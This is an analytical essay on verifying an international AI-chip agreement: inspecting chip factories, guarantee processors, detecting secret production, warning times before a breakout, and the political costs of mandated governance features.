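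The sample also has to be random. In the inspection system Baker sketches, the state first lists the serial number of every chip. Inspectors then choose some of the numbers, and the operator has to present those chips. A minimum holding period would prevent the operator from claiming that the chosen chips had just been shipped. Inspectors should also take chips from many wafers, since a factory could use altered masks for only some of them.

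### Watching the chips being made

Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks during production, mainly for guarantee processors:

1. The parties agree on a design, and the factory makes only that design.
2. If possible, the manufacturing machines are locked to it. A representative of an international body has to authorise any change.
3. Cameras and observers monitor the factory at all times, with perhaps one observer from each major bloc. The staff undergo background checks.
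4. An organisation other than the manufacturer tests every chip. Each production line's chips go to randomly chosen test sites.
5. Chips travel between plants in packaging that shows if anyone has opened it.
6. Inspectors take one finished device in 1,000, feed it unusual inputs, check that tampering triggers its self-disabling mechanism, and compare detailed images of the chip with the design.
7. Each customer receives a random selection of devices.

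They would also publish the whole procedure and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. Secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedure anyway.

The main strength of this scheme is that a cheater has to defeat several checks. Someone who altered one batch would also have to control where it was tested and who received it, and the batch would still have to go undetected in the final sample.

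Some of the checks work less well when the factory belongs to the violating state. If SMIC makes chips only for Chinese data centres, giving customers a random selection of chips moves altered ones from one Chinese data centre to another. The parties could fix this for guarantee processors by pooling the output of factories in several countries, since the chips would all follow the same design, but they would be much less willing to pool their best AI accelerators.

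The machine locks are also uncertain. Aarne and Petrie don't explain how they would work, and a factory that makes hundreds of products couldn't lock its machines to a single design. A small factory that makes only guarantee processors might be able to.

Production oversight also has to cover the secret keys that guarantee processors use to sign their reports. *Technical Options*, Part II of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the matching public keys. Anyone could then compare the lists, and an extra key on one would be a warning that someone had made an unrecorded device.

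### Checking earlier

Inspectors could examine a sample of chips partway through production to see whether they have the required mechanisms, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

Removing a wafer partway through production has two advantages over taking apart a finished chip. Inspectors can photograph the transistors before the factory covers them with wiring, so they don't have to remove any layers and risk damaging the ones below. They can also find a violation sooner. Under the central estimates for leading-edge production, the factory processes a wafer for 14 weeks, and testing and packaging take ten more. Inspectors who removed a wafer in week 5 would see a missing security block 19 weeks before the first chip was packaged.

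Inspectors can't use a wafer removed from production in week 5 to detect changes to wiring that is added in week 10. They would need wafers from several stages, and would still have to test finished chips for altered firmware and settings.

Scher and Thiergart would start even earlier, with repeated tests while engineers are still developing the chip. This is the best opportunity to find a weakness in the design itself. Reviewers could ask why the engineers made a particular choice and look at the alternatives they rejected. The review might take longer than the design work if AI agents can produce a new version in days.

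### The objection from trade secrets

Chipmakers have good reasons to keep inspectors out of their factories. Observers could learn some of the machine settings and process steps that give TSMC its high yields, which taking apart a finished chip doesn't reveal. A half-finished wafer also reveals steps that later layers hide. Baker expects inspections of chipmaking machines to be more disruptive and raise stronger secrecy concerns than inspections of new chips.

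Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only enough access to check compliance. In a chip factory, this could mean examining wafers in a sealed on-site laboratory, with equipment that both sides have checked, and taking away only the result. The inspectors wouldn't need to see how the factory made the wafers.

Baker points out that states have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and countries with nuclear power let international inspectors work close to sensitive equipment. Those arrangements also began with a limited scope. International inspectors monitored research reactors before all of a country's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors began with intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

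The comparison is encouraging but has limits. The location of a missile base has no commercial value, whereas TSMC's process settings would be worth a great deal to SMIC. Baker also thinks that states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, although this could change if they came to see AI as a more urgent threat. His optimism depends on someone first developing inspection methods that protect secrets.

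### A small chip that both sides can check

The strongest reply is to make verification depend less on the secret parts. Petrie and Aarne propose that rival states closely inspect a small, open-source guarantee processor and treat the accelerator as a black box.

An older manufacturing process would make the inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor placed next to the AI chip would take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. They expect this to take less time than redesigning the AI chips, partly because the secure processor can run much more slowly.

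The chip may not be very small, though, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 cores. That is roughly 12 teraflops, about a quarter of the speed of the hypothetical 28 nm accelerator described earlier, so the checking chip might need about 200 square millimetres at 28 nm. At the speed of the best public test, one microscope would take ten months to photograph one layer of a chip that size. A chip that only checked licences would be far smaller.

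They also suggest using FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips. An FPGA's regular structure might be easier to check for hidden changes. The parties could also load different versions of the same logic onto different chips, so that someone who altered the hardware in advance couldn't know which circuit would do which job.

Rival states would still have to agree on who designs the processor. They could design it together. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Weaknesses of this kind are difficult to find by studying the finished design. Joint design would make them harder to insert, because engineers from rival states would have to justify every choice to each other.

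If the states don't trust each other enough for that, each bloc can make its own processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both, and would lock if their outputs differed. China would gain nothing by putting a hidden weakness in its own processor, because the American one would still enforce the rules. Each bloc would mainly have to check that its own processor was in the device and connected properly. The processor could help with this check by signing a random message with a key that the other bloc doesn't have.

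Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the price of an AI chip to 10%. For a $30,000 H100, that would be an extra $1,500.

Duplication still requires both sides to trust the part that compares the two outputs, and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Either bloc could also sabotage the other's AI chips by making its own processor give wrong answers, which would lock them. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, so that one faulty processor can't stop the chip. But with two rival blocs, whoever makes the third processor would decide the result whenever the other two disagree.

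The United States and China could also make the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this swap for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### What still ties the small chip to the AI chip

The enclosure and the processor's place on the AI chip's data path tie the processor to the chip, but only if someone installed the processor and the chip has no other connection.

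An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. A slower processor made with an older process could probably handle only the network data path. It would miss data sent directly between neighbouring chips, unless those chips shared an enclosure and the parties were content to monitor them as a group.

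The AI chip's maker could also build in a hidden connection, or make the chip interpret an instruction differently from its published description. Inspectors can look for extra connections without studying the whole circuit, since a fast data link needs contacts at the edge of the chip or on its surface. To check the instructions, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests rerunning a random sample on trusted hardware and comparing the results. But according to the paper, no one has yet worked out how to use intercepted data to prove that a cluster ran only the declared workload. Inspectors therefore still have to trust the AI chip to some extent, though less than if it contained the governance feature.

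If the treaty relies on the device destroying itself when someone tampers with it, the accelerator's design may matter more. The chip's maker could leave out the microscopic fuses that disable the chip, or include fuses that don't work. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a separate capacitor that sends a damaging surge into the chip. This wouldn't require changing the die, but inspectors would have to test it on real accelerators.

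The guarantee processors would encrypt everything that passes between devices and give the keys only to approved partners, which can keep chips without guarantee processors out of a compliant cluster. But a state that has made 100,000 such chips can connect them to each other instead.

Inspectors would still have to visit the factory that makes the advanced dies, mainly to count them. Every working accelerator should get a guarantee processor, so someone has to confirm that the dies reported as faulty really are. Inspectors would learn much less from counting dies than from reviewing the design, but they would learn the factory's yield, which companies such as SMIC keep secret.

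### Declared production only

All these checks apply only to factories that inspectors know about and chips that the state has declared. Inspectors can't sample a chip that was made in a secret factory or removed before it was counted. Wasil and colleagues list hidden manufacturing capacity as the way to evade factory inspections.

Many treaty proposals don't fully cover even declared production. Six of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include tracking chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Tracking shows where each declared chip goes but not whether it has a working governance feature, so a state could register 100,000 chips that lack one and report all their locations correctly.

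## How soon would others notice, and what would lengthen the warning?

If a state leaves an agreement openly, the other parties know at once and can respond while it makes its chips. If it works in secret, their warning depends mostly on how well inspectors track production in declared factories. With good tracking, they might learn of 100,000 chips without working governance features about five months before a leading-edge state could use them, rather than only after the cluster is running.

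### Leaving openly

A state might expel inspectors, announce its withdrawal or openly start making non-compliant chips. If it has made no preparations, the warning time equals the whole breakout time, which is 16 weeks to about a year for a leading-edge state on the central estimates.

The state can shorten the warning by preparing before it expels the inspectors. Suppose it needs a redesigned die, which takes 50 weeks in the central estimate. If it expels the inspectors when the first wafers enter the factory in week 20, the others have 30 weeks of warning. If it manages to wait until packaging starts in week 36, they have 14 weeks.

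A state could also deny that the expulsion means anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could define refusing to cooperate as a violation, so the other parties wouldn't have to prove what the state was making.

Even a long warning helps only if governments use it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond and didn't prevent the test.

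### Signs of secret production

Baker describes three ways to make AI chips secretly. A state can under-report what a declared factory makes, put undeclared machines in a declared factory, or build a secret factory. Baker lists ways to detect each but doesn't estimate how long detection would take, so most of the times below are assumptions.

The earliest warning would come from employees. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. Software enforces the approval rules, several layers of management sign off, and the process leaves a paper trail. If inspectors interviewed each relevant employee every three months, they would speak to any given person, on average, about six weeks after the change.

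Someone who knows about the change might not report it. If 100 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does so within three months is 78%. With 20 people, it is 26%. These figures may be too high, because a state can choose loyal staff, and some engineers may think the change is routine.

AI agents could also reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the plan.

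The next sign is orders for machines and materials, but a state with a working factory may not need to place any to make a batch of 100,000 chips. Orders are more useful for detecting new factories, which have to order machines years before production. Inspectors with access to suppliers' records might notice an order for an EUV machine within three months. Second-hand older machines could take a year to trace.

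Wafers are a better sign. At a leading-edge factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month, the 2,800 needed for 100,000 H100-class chips are about 0.9% of three months' output. This is a small discrepancy, but inspectors can count individual wafers. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power systems to record production. If inspectors compared these records with the factory's declarations every month and took another month to rule out mistakes, they would be confident within about eight weeks.

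The discrepancy would be much larger in China, where the same computing capacity takes about 10,000 of SMIC's wafers, or roughly a sixth of what the country's most advanced lines produce in three months.

Inspectors could also watch the factory's exits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to do this at former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to control this way because 2,800 wafers weigh only about 360 kilograms.

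Others may next notice purchases of HBM and packaging. A batch of 100,000 chips needs about 1% of the HBM sold worldwide in a quarter, which is too little to notice in market totals. But there are few suppliers, and their records would show an unexpected customer. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, monitoring therefore starts when the memory and processors are made. A state that has stockpiled memory and packages its own chips would make no such purchases for others to notice.

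The last sign is the data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one.

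A new site of 150 megawatts would probably be visible during construction, perhaps before the state started its first wafer. But satellite images don't show what chips are inside, and other buildings use as much power. The 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified average about 75 megawatts each.

Large training runs have a more distinctive pattern of power use, because thousands of chips start and pause together. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably disguise this pattern with a small loss of performance, so it is a useful clue but not proof.

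Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land.

The table shows when each sign would appear if a leading-edge state went back to an earlier design, which takes 34 weeks in the central estimate.

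| Sign | First appears | Time to notice and confirm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff learn of new masks | Week 0 | About 6 weeks, if someone talks | Assumption: interviews every 3 months |
| Orders for machines | Only for new capacity | 3 to 12 months | Assumption |
| Wafer counts don't match | Week 4 | 8 weeks | Assumption: monthly checks |
| Memory or packaging orders | Weeks 4 to 20 | 4 to 13 weeks | Assumption |
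| A large cluster starts up | Weeks 30 to 34 | Days to weeks | Estimate in the draft treaty's commentary |

### What chip accounting can rule out

Chip accounting compares how many chips factories have made with how many someone can trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

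Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced, and they use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is ten times the 100,000-chip benchmark used here.

The limit may also be too low, because outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The facilities in Epoch AI's survey of large data centres contained only 15% of the chips. A government could also order a company to hand over chips that outsiders had already traced to that company.

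The gap has probably grown since. The world had roughly 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, and if 5% were still untraced, that would be 2.2 million.

An error of that size would hide a secret batch of 100,000 new chips. The parties could solve this by keeping a separate account of all chips made after the treaty takes effect. The draft treaty would require states to register their clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

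The old stock would remain a problem, because monitoring factories wouldn't reveal chips that a state had hidden before the agreement.

### How much warning is left

The next table assumes that inspectors track production well enough to be sure of a violation eight weeks after the state starts processing, diverting or shipping chips. If the state builds a new factory, the table assumes that inspectors are sure one year after construction starts. The target is 100,000 H100-equivalents, except in the last two rows, where it is 500 to 10,000.

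| State and route | Breakout time | Others are sure | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge: feature added only at assembly | 16 weeks | Week 8 | 8 weeks |
| Leading-edge: earlier design | 34 weeks | Week 12 | 22 weeks |
| Leading-edge: redesigned die | 50 weeks | Week 28 | 22 weeks |
| China: drops features it had adopted | 39 weeks | Week 12 | 27 weeks |
| China: diverts all of Huawei's current output | 6 weeks | Week 8 | None |
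| No fabrication: buys finished chips | 4 to 13 weeks | Week 8 | None to 5 weeks |
| Existing 28 nm factory | 2 to 4 years | 8 weeks after the first wafers | 8 to 16 months |
| No fabrication: builds a 28 nm factory | 4.5 to 8 years | A year into construction | 3 to 6 years |

A state with only a design team would follow one of the leading-edge rows if a foreign foundry colluded with it.

Redesigning the die takes 16 weeks longer than reusing an old design, but it gives others the same amount of warning because nobody notices the design work. If the treaty required states to register their designs, and an employee reported an unregistered one in week 6, others would have 44 weeks of warning.

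If the first sign others notice is the running cluster, they get no warning for the first six rows, because the violator already has its computing power by the time anyone else is sure.

Diverting chips slowly gives others more time to respond if they notice. Diverting a tenth of Huawei's output would take 14 months to reach the target, so detection after eight weeks would leave a year. But a 10% shortfall is easier to explain away than a complete halt in deliveries.

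Whether the warning is long enough depends on the response. Suppose the other parties need four weeks to agree on and impose an export ban. With an earlier design, the ban starts in week 16, four weeks before packaging. The ban could then stop a state that relies on foreign packaging or memory and has no stockpile. If the feature is added only at assembly, the ban starts in week 12, when the packages are already finished.

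Making rival chips takes longer. If the other parties also went back to an earlier design as soon as they were sure of the violation, their chips would be ready in week 46, 12 weeks after the violator's. They could respond sooner if the treaty's features didn't lock the chips they already had.

Political delays could use up much of the warning time. Under the draft treaty, an executive council approves inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions generally require consensus. Unless the treaty made an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own factories.

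### What would lengthen the warning

Registers of chip factories and lithography machines would mainly help against secret factories, which inspections of declared sites can miss. According to Baker's history of nuclear inspections, the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably, and Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger version. Many of the IAEA's discoveries began with tips from national intelligence agencies, so a register of machines would also need agencies that look for missing machines.

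The number of factories to watch is still small. Scher and colleagues say most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

Their draft treaty would also halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. This would make detection simpler, though it wouldn't slow illicit production. Inspectors who found AI chips from such a factory wouldn't need to examine the chips' governance features, because making any AI chips there would be a violation. The factory could keep making phone processors, so inspectors would still have to distinguish those from AI chips, which Scher and colleagues think would be easy.

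Splitting the supply chain so that no bloc can make an AI chip alone could lengthen the warning the most. One bloc might make the processors and another the memory. A violator would then have to build the missing stage, which could take years. But the parties would also have to limit stockpiles of parts such as HBM.

This is probably also the least realistic measure. China already has every stage, though with worse equipment, and would have to give one up. The United States is spending heavily to bring more stages home. Each side would have to trust the other not to cut off supplies in an unrelated dispute.

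Joint custody of masks would be a smaller step. Inspectors from rival states would keep the masks for AI chips in a store that neither side could open alone. If one side seized the masks, the other would know at once. But a state could instead make new masks from its data files in about four weeks, so inspectors would also have to monitor the mask makers. Custody wouldn't help if the state could disable the governance feature through firmware or leave it out at assembly.

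The most drastic option is to stop making AI chips and destroy the existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that this would lengthen breakout time, since a violator would first have to restore production. As long as monitoring works, they don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing every useful application of the chips.

| Measure | Likely gain | Main cost | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
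| Register factories and lithography machines | Years against a secret factory, little against a declared one | Regular inspections, reports on every machine moved | China, if it has machines or parts that evaded export controls |
| Register designs and mask orders | Up to 22 weeks for a redesigned die | Slower product launches | Nvidia, Huawei and other designers |
| Halt factories that inspectors can't monitor | Less time spent proving a violation | Lost output, up to 880,000 H100-equivalents a year if it stopped Huawei | The state that owns the factory |
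| Split the supply chain | Months to years, if stockpiles are small | Dependence on a rival for routine supplies | The United States and China |
| Joint custody of masks | About 4 weeks | Inspectors on duty day and night | Foundries and their customers |
| End AI chip production | Months or more | The benefits of new chips | Almost the whole industry |

### Features can push buyers towards domestic chips

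Required features may also shorten the warning in the long run. A state that doesn't trust foreign chips has a reason to develop its own, and it can then break out much faster than a state that has to buy chips.

Suspicion alone can affect purchases, as China showed in 2025. On 31 July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules for China. The regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It presented no public evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued publicly against adding them.

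Chinese officials then discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause production. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

It is hard to say how much the security concern mattered, because Beijing already wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Chinese AI labs also still preferred Nvidia's chips for training. But the dispute began less than three months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, when no exported chip had to carry the features it proposed. Nvidia's new monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds could raise the same suspicion.

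Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown and location locks, because these would give a few producing countries control over the importers' infrastructure. He also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion.

The pressure to switch to domestic chips should be weaker under a treaty that applies to everyone, since switching wouldn't avoid the governance features. It is strongest before a treaty, when only American chips have them. Governments that want a treaty later therefore have a reason to let other countries help design and control the features from the start.

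### The time left to introduce features

Ansari also warns that the features may arrive too late. He uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the features to spread, so work that started in earnest at the beginning of 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. He estimates that chip production will stop being concentrated enough to make the features enforceable between about 2032 and 2036. If that happens at the early end of the range, the features would arrive too late even if development took only 18 months.

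Better methods for training across many sites could also weaken the controls. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this approach can work for the largest models.

These dates are rough, and four years may overestimate how long the features would take to spread. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had the features, 70% of the world's capacity would have them after one year and 91% after two. A production cap would slow the spread. The older chips would also still exist, with about 440 times the computing power of the benchmark.

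Foreign governments have mostly lost the opportunity to impose governance features on China's chips. They can slow its chip industry with export controls, but they can't make Huawei add these features unless Beijing agrees.
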